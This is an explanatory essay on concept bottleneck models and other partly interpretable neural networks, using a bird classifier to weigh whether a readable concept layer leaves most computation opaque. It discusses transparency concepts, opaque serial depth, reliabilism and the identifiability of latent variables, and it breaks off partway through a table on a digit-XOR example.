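# Whether an interpretable latent layer leaves most of a neural network opaque

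## Networks with one interpretable layer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. In an ordinary network, nobody decides what the numbers in the middle layers stand for. Designers constrain an interpretable layer so that each number should correspond to an idea a person can name, such as "black wings". A hybrid network combines such a layer with ordinary layers that nobody has interpreted. People can read the interpretable layer, but critics argue that most of the computation happens in the other layers and stays hidden.

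Most of this work concerns images. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on one popular design, the concept bottleneck model, and over 80% of those papers dealt only with images. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals by first predicting their attributes. End-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to an answer, soon became more accurate than those systems, and the 2020 paper revived the earlier approach with modern networks.

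### A bird classifier in two steps

One of Koh and colleagues' classifiers identifies the species of a bird in a photograph. They used a public dataset of 11,788 photographs covering 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for features such as wing colour and beak shape. The network first predicts the 112 attributes, then predicts the species from those attributes alone.

Write x for the photograph, c for the list of attributes and y for the species. The model is a chain:

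x → c → y, with c = g(x) and y = f(c)

The whole network therefore computes f(g(x)), where the encoder g turns the input x into the values of the interpretable layer and the head f turns those values into the output. Each attribute is a concept, a property that people have a name for and that one variable in the layer should represent. Where predictions need to be distinguished from true labels, a hat marks the prediction, so ĉ = g(x) is what the encoder computes and c is what the annotators recorded.

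The encoder is Inception-v3, a deep image-recognition network, and the head is a single linear layer. For each species, the head multiplies every attribute's value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights for a crow are +2 for black wings, +0.5 for a black bill and −3 for a yellow belly, and that the encoder gives those attributes the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The crow's score is then 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.9, and the model predicts the species with the highest score. The real head has 22,400 such weights, 112 for each of 200 species, all used in the same way. Knab and colleagues describe this pattern as typical of the field, with a high-capacity encoder and a head that designers keep simple enough to read.

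People often call the values in the middle layer latent variables. The tutorial *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (2022) gives the strict statistical definition of a latent variable as a variable in the model whose value nobody observes. Deep learning researchers use the term more loosely for the values in almost any hidden layer. The bird attributes are only partly latent, because annotators supply them for training but the network has to compute them for each new photograph.

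The head receives only c, so c has to contain everything in the photograph that bears on the species. The word "bottleneck" refers to this assumption. Statisticians write it as y ⊥ x | c, which means that once the attributes are known, the photograph adds no information about the species. An incomplete concept set breaks the assumption. For example, if two species shared all 112 attribute labels, a head that received only the true labels could not tell them apart.

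### Two losses and three ways to train

Converting an ordinary network takes little work. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have as many units as there are concepts, and add a second loss. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. For the bird classifier the two losses are:

- concept loss: L_C = −Σⱼ [cⱼ log ĉⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) log(1 − ĉⱼ)], summed over the attributes j
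- task loss: L_Y = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the head gives to the correct species

The concept loss is small when the encoder assigns values near 1 to present attributes and near 0 to absent ones. The task loss is small when the head puts most of its probability on the right bird. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining the two losses, which differ mainly in what the head receives as input during its training.

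| Scheme | Losses that shape the encoder | Head's input in training | Head's input in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept loss | True labels, each 0 or 1 | Predicted probabilities |
| Sequential | Concept loss | Scores from the finished encoder | Scores from the same encoder |
| Joint | Concept loss and task loss | Scores from an encoder that is still changing | Scores from the finished encoder |

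Under independent training, the head and the encoder are trained separately and then combined. The head learns from clean labels but then has to work with the encoder's guesses, such as 0.7. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing. The mismatch is larger than this suggests in the bird case, because Koh and colleagues replaced the noisy original annotations with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were annotated with black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. All training photographs of a species therefore share one list of attributes, and an independent head trains on at most 200 distinct inputs.

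Sequential training removes the mismatch by fitting the encoder first, freezing it, and then fitting the head to the encoder's outputs. The head can then adjust to the encoder's systematic errors.

Joint training minimises a weighted sum, L_Y + λL_C, over both parts at once, where λ sets how much the concept labels count (0.01 in the bird classifier). As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential scheme. In between, errors in classifying the species also change the encoder's weights, so the concept values can drift from their labels towards whatever helps the head. This drift is one way leakage can arise, where a concept variable carries information beyond its label.

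### Interventions and side channels

An intervention sets a concept variable to a chosen value and recomputes the output without retraining the network. In the invented example, someone who can see that the bird's belly is yellow changes the yellow-belly value from 0.1 to 1. The crow's score drops from 1.9 to 1.8 + 0.4 − 3 = −0.8, and another species probably now has the highest score.

In the sequential and joint bird classifiers, the head receives logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities between 0 and 1. A probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit, so there is no obvious number to enter for an attribute that is present. Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data if the attribute is present, and to the 5th if it is absent. They also change related attributes together, because a person who reports the wing colour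 has also answered whether the wings are red, black or brown.

This kind of intervention changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee, which might help predict the severity of the disease without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could then improve the prediction, even though reducing the actual swelling would not help the joint.

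All this relies on the concepts being the only route to the output. When the concept set is incomplete, designers sometimes add a side channel, a path from the input to the output that bypasses the named concepts. The head then computes y = f(c, z), where c is the set of concept values and z is a set of unlabelled values. A residual, which adds back information that the concepts left out, is one kind of side channel. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can then cleanly intervene on a single concept, because z may carry information about the same concept. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, still class such networks as interpretable by design, but accept that they give up part of the match between explanation and computation to gain capability.

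### Why people build them

Koh and colleagues open with the example of a radiologist grading a knee x-ray with a model's help. She might want to know whether the model classified the joint space as too narrow, or what it would have predicted had it detected a bone spur. With a concept layer, she can check the first by reading the layer's values and the second by changing one of them. If she thinks a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that value and get a new grade. The approach suits medicine partly because doctors already define many diagnoses through standard signs, so the list of concepts exists before anyone trains a network. Birdwatching has a similar but smaller advantage, since most people can report a wing colour before they can name the species.

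Knab and colleagues name healthcare, finance and law as the high-stakes fields where a lack of transparency does the most damage. They also mention debugging. When a network mistakes a living room for a bedroom, the concept layer helps show whether the encoder detected a bed that was not there or the head misclassified the room despite correct concepts.

The main alternative is post-hoc interpretability, which explains a trained network that was not constrained to be interpretable. A typical method is the probe, a small classifier that tries to recover a concept such as "black wings" from a hidden layer. Koh and colleagues object that even when a probe succeeds, it is unclear how to change the layer to alter only that concept, which makes it hard to test whether the concept affects the output. Making every layer readable would avoid this problem, but Knab and colleagues consider that often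 impractical for data as complex as images. As a compromise, a network with a concept layer makes only that layer readable.

### Other ways to constrain a layer

The concept bottleneck constrains each unit of the encoder's output and usually the form of the head. It leaves the inside of the encoder free, because the concept loss penalises wrong values of ĉ regardless of how the encoder computed them. Variants relax different parts of this design. Concept embedding models (covered in a lecture in the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) course) replace each single number with a blend of two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", weighted by the predicted probability. Label-free versions use a language model to list concepts and a model trained on images and text to score them, so nobody has to annotate photographs by hand.

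Other designs constrain different things. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) fits several of them into one scheme, made up of an encoder and a head. The encoder consists of a backbone that produces a hidden representation and a map from that representation to concepts. The head maps the concepts to the prediction. The paper also diagrams Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer.

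**Concept whitening.** Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, constrain the axes of one layer and leave the layers before and after it unconstrained. Their module replaces batch normalisation, a routine step that rescales a layer's values. It first "whitens" the values, so that each unit has mean zero and variance one and no two units correlate. Whitened data stay whitened under any rotation, so the module can then rotate the axes until example images of the first concept score as high as possible on the first axis, images of the second concept on the second, and so on. The examples can come from a separate dataset, so the bird photographs would need no attribute labels. If the layer has more axes than there are concepts, the extra axes are unnamed, but later layers still receive their values. Chen, Bei and Rudin present the method as a way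 to understand some of what a network does, but not to understand its computations fully.

**Self-explaining networks.** Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression and loosen it. Their model is

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

where h₁ to hₖ are concept scores and the weights θ are no longer constants but outputs of a second network that also takes x as its input. (Here f is the whole model and not only the head.) With no further constraint, they observe, this would be no more interpretable than any deep network. So they add a penalty, ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖, where ∇ₓf is the rate at which the output really changes with the input and J holds the corresponding rates for the concept scores. The penalty is small when the output changes as it would if the weights stood still, and near any one photograph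 the network then behaves like a linear model. The number of concepts has to be small, and the scores have to retain enough information to reconstruct the input. The second network stays free, and it holds most of the model's capacity by design. It also gives the input a path to the output that goes around the concept scores, although that path can act only by reweighting them. No one labels the concepts in advance: a person works out what each one means from the training images that score highest on it.

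**Prototype layers.** *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network whose readable units are comparisons with examples. Convolutional layers turn a bird photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. The next layer stores ten prototype vectors of the same kind for each species. It measures the distance from each prototype to all 49 regions, converts the distances into similarities and keeps the highest for each prototype. A linear head uses these scores to predict the species. During training, a projection step replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph of its own species, so a person can look at the patch it came from, perhaps the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Training needs no labels for parts of the bird. The constraints apply to the prototypes and the head, but not to the convolutional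 layers, which determine which patches count as similar.

**Disentangled autoencoders.** An autoencoder squeezes an input into a short list of latent values and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. It has a decoder where the bird classifier has a head, and its output is the photograph again. The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe as two coupled models that support each other, encodes each input as a probability distribution over latent values z and not as a single point. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, study a version that maximises

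E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the distance between the encoder's distribution q and a fixed distribution p in which all the latent variables are independent, and a β above 1 increases the penalty. This is meant to produce a disentangled representation, in which each latent unit responds to one factor of variation in the data, such as position or colour, and is largely unaffected by the others. Burgess and colleagues conjecture that disentanglement happens because the penalty limits how much information the latent units carry. They suggest that factors that help reconstruction by different amounts should get different shares of this capacity, and that the model can allocate different shares only by putting the factors in separate units.

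The constraint on the latent layer is purely statistical. The encoder and decoder are ordinary networks, and the training objective has no terms for features such as wings or beaks. To interpret a unit, a person varies its value from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, watches how the reconstructed image changes, and chooses a name for the unit.

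## What it means to call the rest of the model opaque

The argument that a hybrid network still hides most of its computation has four premises:

1. The interpretable layer shows the state of the computation at a single point.
2. Most of the computation happens before that point, in the encoder.
3. Someone who knows a result does not thereby know how the network reached it.
4. Faults in the encoder can reach the output without looking like faults in the layer.

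If all four hold, a person can read every value in the layer and still not understand most of what the network does, and still miss some of the ways it goes wrong.

The premise about a single point follows from what a layer is. The premise that most computation comes earlier is a matter of arithmetic, once someone has decided what to count. The premise that knowing a result differs from knowing how it came about is conceptual. Two bird encoders could give identical values for "black wings" on every test photograph, one by responding to the wings and the other by responding to the scenery in which black-winged birds usually appear. Nobody could tell from the values which encoder was which. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes any readable intermediate state as a snapshot, "far from an explanation of the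 algorithm involved". It makes an exception for chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer, because that text often lays out the reasoning step by step, which a list of bird attributes does not.

The claim about hidden faults is empirical. In a strict bottleneck, the encoder affects the output only through the concept values, so a fault that changes the output must also change at least one value. A person would still miss the fault if the value looked plausible. For example, the encoder that relies on scenery gives the right value until a bird appears somewhere unusual. Faults can also affect the output through leakage and side channels. Only experiments can show how often such faults occur. Without them, the argument establishes only that much of the computation is unread, which may or may not matter to the person using the model.

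### Opaque in what sense

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes several meanings of transparency, which he treats as the opposite of opacity. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. This can be judged by the size of the whole model or by the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree, for example, may have thousands of branches, while each prediction follows one short path. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure, such as having a proof that it always arrives at the same solution.

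The bird classifier's encoder fails both simulatability and decomposability by a wide margin. The head, the supposedly readable part, is a less obvious case, but it is also hard to simulate. A person could score one species by hand with 112 multiplications, but scoring all 200 takes 22,400, or about 31 hours at five seconds per multiplication. Lipton denies that linear models are inherently interpretable, since one with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

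The head does better on decomposability, because each weight links a named attribute to a named species. However, Lipton also requires a model's inputs to have a clear meaning, and the head's inputs are the encoder's outputs. The head is therefore decomposable only if the encoder's values match their labels. Lipton also warns that weights are fragile. For example, vaccination can have a positive or negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, a weight of +2 for black wings describes crows only in combination with the other 111 weights.

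In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and data used. Creel argues that a system can have any one of these without the others.

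A neural network can be opaque even though anyone with the weights can trace every step, so pointing to this traceability does not answer the critics. Creel accepts that someone could trace thousands of artificial neurons responding to an image and so predict the classification. It would still be unclear why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed, because the observer would know all the arithmetic but not the learned algorithm. A concept layer shows part of this algorithm, that the network goes from attributes to species, but how it gets from pixels to attributes remains unknown.

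Run transparency covers faults that nobody could find in the weights. Creel's examples include telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays flip bits in the stored data. A milder case is the majority vote that produced the bird classifier's labels. A user would have to learn about it from the paper, because neither the concept values nor the head's weights reveal it.

Opacity can also mean secrecy. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) design explanations for lenders who must justify each refusal but want to keep their full set of rules from competitors. If the real rule is "income below 5K", the lender might cite "income below 5K and age 20 or under", which is true of the applicant and reveals less about the model. The lender still understands the model, whereas a deep encoder is opaque even to its designers.

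### Definitions that stop at the layer

Some researchers define interpretability so that a network can qualify even if nobody understands its encoder. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this explicitly. They work at Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B. Their definition concerns attributions, which divide an output score among the variables that produced it, and it has five conditions:

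- Nativeness: the variables in the attribution take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If Δℓ is the observed change in the output score and Δ̂ℓ is the predicted change, then |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a chosen tolerance.
- Validity: the interventions produce states of a kind that the model met in training.
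- Interpretation: the description attached to each variable accurately states what the variable encodes.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen fraction ζ of the prediction, and the attribution reports the remainder.

The invented crow example shows how much of this comes from the architecture. The weight for "yellow belly" is −3, so when someone raises its value from 0.1 to 1, the attribution predicts a change of −3 × 0.9 = −2.7. The score falls by exactly that amount, from 1.9 to −0.8. A linear head guarantees this agreement whatever the encoder has learned. It also guarantees nativeness, and coverage is complete because the score depends on the input only through the concepts. Validity depends on choosing sensible values, so Koh and colleagues used percentiles from the training data when they intervened on logits.

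Whether the interpretation condition holds depends on what the encoder learned. Madsen and colleagues treat leakage as a failure of this condition. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes information about gender. The attribution still correctly predicts the effect of changing the variable, but the label is incomplete.

None of the five conditions concerns how the encoder computes its values. Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to specified queries and "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". A critic could accept that Steerling-8B, whose concept module holds 4% of its parameters, meets the definition and still argue that most of the model is opaque. The thresholds also matter a good deal. With ζ set at 0.5, a model could qualify while half of each prediction remained unattributed.

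*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines a function as interpretable to a person if its output, translated into human terms, always matches the answer that person works out from the input, also translated into human terms. For example, if a model labels a picture of a zero "even", and a person who recognises the digit also concludes "even", the answers match for that picture. Interpretability on this account is relative to a particular user and a matter of degree, since the answers may match for only some inputs.

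Checking every input is hopeless. Even a 10 × 10 image of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore bring in a smaller set of concepts C and require that

I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0

for every input feature Xⱼ outside C. Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, so the condition is close to the bottleneck assumption behind the bird classifier. The model then splits into P(Y | C) and P(C | X), and they conclude that an explanation of the output can concentrate on P(Y | C), which is the head.

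This is a real simplification, but it seems to achieve less than one might expect. The bird classifier has 112 yes-or-no attributes and so 2¹¹² possible combinations, more than the tiny image has. Its head is manageable because it is linear. More importantly, Barbiero and colleagues require a sound translation, meaning that the model's concept and the person's concept apply to the same objects. Whether that holds for every possible photograph depends on the encoder, P(C | X), so the hard part of the verification is now there. In practice, designers compare the encoder's values with human labels on a sample, and Barbiero and colleagues warn that agreement on training samples does not guarantee agreement on unseen ones.

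*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, makes the demand on the encoder more explicit. The model must share the user's meaning for each concept, the concepts' values must determine the output, and the model must combine them in ways simple enough for the user to follow. Sharing the user's meaning requires that any change to an object that raises a concept's score for the user also raises it for the model. For example, enlarging an apple should raise the model's value for "size". This test still concerns the encoder's behaviour and not its mechanism, so an encoder could pass even if no one had worked out how it computes the concepts.

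### Four ways to measure the bulk

Whether "most" of a network lies outside its readable part depends on the unit of measurement. There are at least four candidates.

The simplest measure is the share of parameters. The bird classifier's head has 22,400 weights, plus 200 constants if each species has one. Its encoder, Inception-v3, has about 22 million parameters once a layer of 112 concepts replaces its original output layer. The head holds about one in a thousand of the model's parameters.

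The head's share of the compute is even smaller than its share of the weights. Inception-v3 applies the same small filters at many positions in the image, so it uses most of its weights many times, and a single photograph takes about 5 billion multiplications. The head uses each weight once and accounts for fewer than one multiplication in 200,000.

Opaque serial depth measures the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate state. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, developed it for language models. They wanted to know how much reasoning a model could do, one step after another, without writing any of it down. Counting layers would be unsatisfactory, because layers differ in complexity and people disagree about what counts as one. They instead treat the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers,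 for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of a network f with S parameters is then

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (the longest path in C)

where the minimum covers every circuit that computes f and whose size is at most polynomial in S. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which could give any network a misleadingly small depth. Since nobody can search all possible circuits, the published figures are upper bounds, which come from writing out one circuit and measuring it.

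Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Multiplying 112 attributes by their weights takes one step, because no multiplication depends on another's result. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. The head of the bird classifier therefore needs 1 + 7 = 8 steps to compute each species' score. A typical layer of Inception-v3 adds about a thousand products and replaces negative results with zero, which takes around 12 steps. The longest path runs through 48 layers, so the encoder has a depth of roughly 600.

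The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of the circuit between points marked as readable. If only the photograph and the species scores are readable, the bird classifier's depth is about 608. Marking the concept layer as readable too reduces it to about 600. A readable layer halfway through the network would cut the depth roughly in half, so the layer's position matters much more than the number of concepts in it.

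The last measure is the share of the output left unexplained. Madsen and colleagues write the score for an output y as

ℓ(y) = φ₁(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

where φ₁ to φₙ are the contributions of the concepts and ρ is the residual that no concept accounts for. The share still needs a convention, because contributions can be negative. Suppose a side channel adds 0.6 to the crow's score, raising it from 1.9 to 2.5. The concepts then supply 1.9/2.5 = 76% of the total. If the sizes are added without their signs, the concepts supply 2.5 out of 3.1, or 81%. In the real bird classifier, which has no side channel, the unexplained share is zero on either convention.

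| Measure for the bird classifier | Encoder | Head | Share outside the readable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 22 million | 22,600 | 99.9% |
| Multiplications per photograph | about 5 billion | 22,400 | over 99.999% |
| Serial depth | about 600 | 8 | about 99% |
| Output not attributed to concepts | – | – | 0% |

Critics and defenders can both cite a figure from this table. The zero covers only what happens after the encoder has finished, so it would still be zero if the encoder detected every attribute from the scenery. The three large figures can mislead in the opposite direction, because they measure how much computation there is, not how hard it is to understand. For example, blurring an image takes millions of multiplications but can be explained in one sentence.

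The size measures can also give conflicting results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 language models. The bound was 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so a 27-fold increase in size went with a 2.6-fold increase in depth. They also tested a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its sub-networks. This model had 91 billion parameters but a depth of 4,096, less than half the 11,268 that the same automated method gave for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They calculated the Gemma figure for a much longer text, but by their own formula length adds only about a hundred steps.

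### Who decides what counts as readable

Opaque serial depth depends partly on judgment, because someone has to choose which points to mark as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines DiffusionGemma, a language model that drafts many words in parallel and refines them over repeated rounds. With the network and circuit unchanged, the model's opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate state between rounds counts as readable, and 28.6 times if it does not.

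Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two tests for deciding this. The first is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point. From the bird classifier's concept layer, someone could answer "Did the network assign a high value to black wings?" but not "Which part of the photograph led it to do so?" The second test is what training rewarded. If training rewarded a state for imitating human text or for looking good to people, there is some reason to expect its contents to be understandable, though other pressures in training weaken that reason.

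*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the second idea into a stricter standard. A readable point must start out producing material humans can understand, such as text, because of the model's initial training. Developers must not expand its outputs beyond that material or modify the model to treat them as some other kind of data. Training must also not pass gradients, the signals used to adjust each weight, back through the point. Sheffield and colleagues worry that doing so will push the readable state towards whatever helps the later layers, with no corresponding human meaning.

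Joint training of a concept bottleneck does this, unlike sequential training. Sheffield and colleagues wrote their standard for language models, and a layer of numerical concept scores would probably fail other parts of it however the layer was trained. Still, the requirement about gradients gives a principled reason to trust a sequentially trained layer more than a jointly trained one. It makes little difference to how much of the bird classifier counts as opaque, since not counting the concept layer as readable raises the depth only from about 600 to 608.

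### The measuring-instrument objection

A doctor can rely on a blood test without understanding its chemistry because others have checked the test against known cases. If this is reasonable, the same might be true of an encoder that detects black wings or bone spurs. Its users would need evidence that its outputs are correct, but they would not need to understand its 22 million parameters.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend this view for medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, where they call it computational reliabilism. According to *Transparent AI* (2021), a reply to their article, they hold that adding an interpretable predictor cannot fully overcome a model's opacity. So they accept something close to the critics' conclusion, but deny that this opacity prevents anyone from having good reason to believe the model's outputs.

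Durán (2026) gives the latest version in *Beyond Transparency*. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable system produced it, and a system is reliable if it tends to be right across an appropriate range of cases. Durán looks for three kinds of evidence: the algorithm's technical performance, its grounding in scientific concepts and expert knowledge, and its acceptance by research communities that scrutinise the results. A good track record is not enough. He compares this to a microscope, which scientists trust because of the optical laws behind its design and calibration, the skill of the observer, and a community able to judge the observer's reports.

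Durán argues that a network can be accurate and still unreliable. His main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to separate photographs of convicted or wanted people from photographs of people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was more than memorisation. Durán calls the system unreliable because criminality is a social and legal category, and nothing in the study of crime supports reading it from a face. He adds that inspecting the network's inner functions would not justify its classifications, since those same functions produced them.

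That last step is hasty, because a concept layer in this network might have listed the curvature of the mouth and the distance between the eyes, and readers would then have seen that the output rested on irrelevant features. Durán partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that a defender of explanation methods could identify high-level features and compare them with what experts know. The example therefore gives some support to the view that a readable layer is enough, since finding the problem would not have required examining the encoder.

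The objection also applies better to hybrid networks than to ordinary ones. A user can check an end-to-end bird classifier only on its final answers. With a concept layer, the encoder acts as 112 small instruments, and the user can check each one against human labels. If 2 of the 112 work poorly, the user can ignore or correct them.

The objection also has support from physics. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) write that a precise explanation of a model's inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that reliability is often a better goal. They also point out that opacity has several sources, such as poorly understood input data and uncertainty about which real-world features the model tracks. Understanding how the encoder works would not remove all of these sources.

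### When validation stops carrying over

One weakness of the comparison with instruments is that somebody understands how a thermometer works, even if its user may not. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so an engineer can predict without a test that a mercury thermometer will fail at −50 °C. Engineers can use their knowledge of the mechanism to work out the limits within which the validation applies. Optical laws serve the same purpose for Durán's microscope. Nobody has a comparable theory of what Inception-v3 learned about wings, so the evidence for its reliability covers photographs like those in the test set, and it is often unclear which new photographs are similar enough. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the principles that justify scientists' reliance on deep learning are philosophically novel. If that is correct, it is another reason for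 caution about the analogy.

Lipton describes a medical model, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that passed the usual validation but would have failed in use. It predicted the risk of death from pneumonia, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was accurate because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would receive less treatment and the prediction would become false. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since their records would have shown the same pattern.

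Critics of black boxes often cite this case, but it supports their argument against hybrid networks less than one might expect, because asthma is a named variable. In a network with a concept layer and a linear head, the fault would appear as a negative weight linking asthma to the risk of death, and a doctor reading the head could object to it. The comparable fault for premise 4 lies one stage earlier, in an encoder that infers "asthma" from something that merely accompanies it in the training data. Both the weight and the inferred value would look sensible until the accompanying sign disappeared.

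Readable models can also be vulnerable to changes in conditions. Lipton notes that FICO produces credit scores with logistic regression, a simple, readable model. People can improve their scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them look safer without making them more likely to repay. FICO acknowledges that people can manipulate their ratings, and Lipton warns that this may undermine the scores' predictive power.

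Validation also needs an independent way to find the right answer. This is easy for black wings because a person can look at the bird. Creel describes a harder case at the Large Hadron Collider, where software keeps about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second and discards the rest. Some physicists want to understand any new sorting algorithm because so much depends on the events it discards. Nobody can check those events for mistakes once they are gone.

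Rare errors are another difficulty. Durán accepts that a reliable algorithm will sometimes be wrong, and he discusses a challenge from the philosopher Paul Humphreys about errors that are serious but too infrequent to affect the statistics. For example, a system that misreads one x-ray in ten thousand could pass most validation studies. Durán thinks reliabilism can meet the challenge with further conditions. Even so, good grounds for believing an output are not always good grounds for acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) argue that there is a similar gap between epistemic and normative justification in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*.

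Researchers can sometimes find hidden errors by comparing two systems, without understanding either one. Creel reports that scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. The differences exposed previously unknown coding errors, but to bring the packages into full agreement, the team then had to check details such as the accuracy of numerical integration. The first step, comparing outputs, would also work for encoders. Someone could train two of them separately and look for photographs on which their concept values disagree. This would work less well than it did for the cosmologists, because two encoders trained on the same photographs may learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong values.

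## Whether a unit means what its label says

A variable labelled "black wings" is useful to a reader only if it tracks black wings. Designers choose the label, but training determines what the variable responds to. A latent variable is identifiable if the data and the constraints on the model leave only one possible meaning for it, apart from harmless changes such as listing the variables in a different order. If a variable is not identifiable, several networks can fit the data equally well while using it for different things. More data of the same kind will not determine which of these networks training produces.

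### Latent variables without labels

Disentangled autoencoders learn their latent variables from images without concept labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this method cannot disentangle the variables without further assumptions about the model and the data.

A small example shows why. Suppose that two independent factors, size z₁ and brightness z₂, determine every image in a collection, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

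u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and have the same normal distribution. A decoder can compute z₁ and z₂ from u₁ and u₂ and then produce the same image as before. The two models therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities, but changing u₁ alters both size and brightness. The images alone provide no basis for an autoencoder to learn z rather than u.

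The theorem generalises this to any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to remix them so that every new variable depends on every old one and the overall distribution stays the same. This holds even for uniform distributions, where a rotation like the one above would not work.

Locatello and colleagues argue that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real images have structure and a method might have built-in tendencies that suit it. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images whose true factors were known. They compared six methods, including the β-VAE, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (a seed fixes the random numbers training starts from). Method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together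 explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest.

They also found no way to identify good runs without the true labels. When they chose settings using one dataset and one measure, then reused them on the same dataset and measure with a new seed, the settings did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time. This fell to 54.9% when both the dataset and the measure changed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer paper on the same question, adds that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. If someone varies a unit, sees the image grow and names the unit "size", the name may be right for that network but may not fit the same unit after another run.

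### Right answers from wrong concepts

Labels for the final answer help less than one might expect. Suppose that each input is a pair of handwritten digits, each either 0 or 1, and that the network has to say whether they differ. The correct answer is y = c₁ XOR c₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the digits is 1. The designers build this rule into the head and train the encoder using only the correct values of y. Training could then produce an encoder that labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

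| True digits | Correct answer | Digits in the concept layer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

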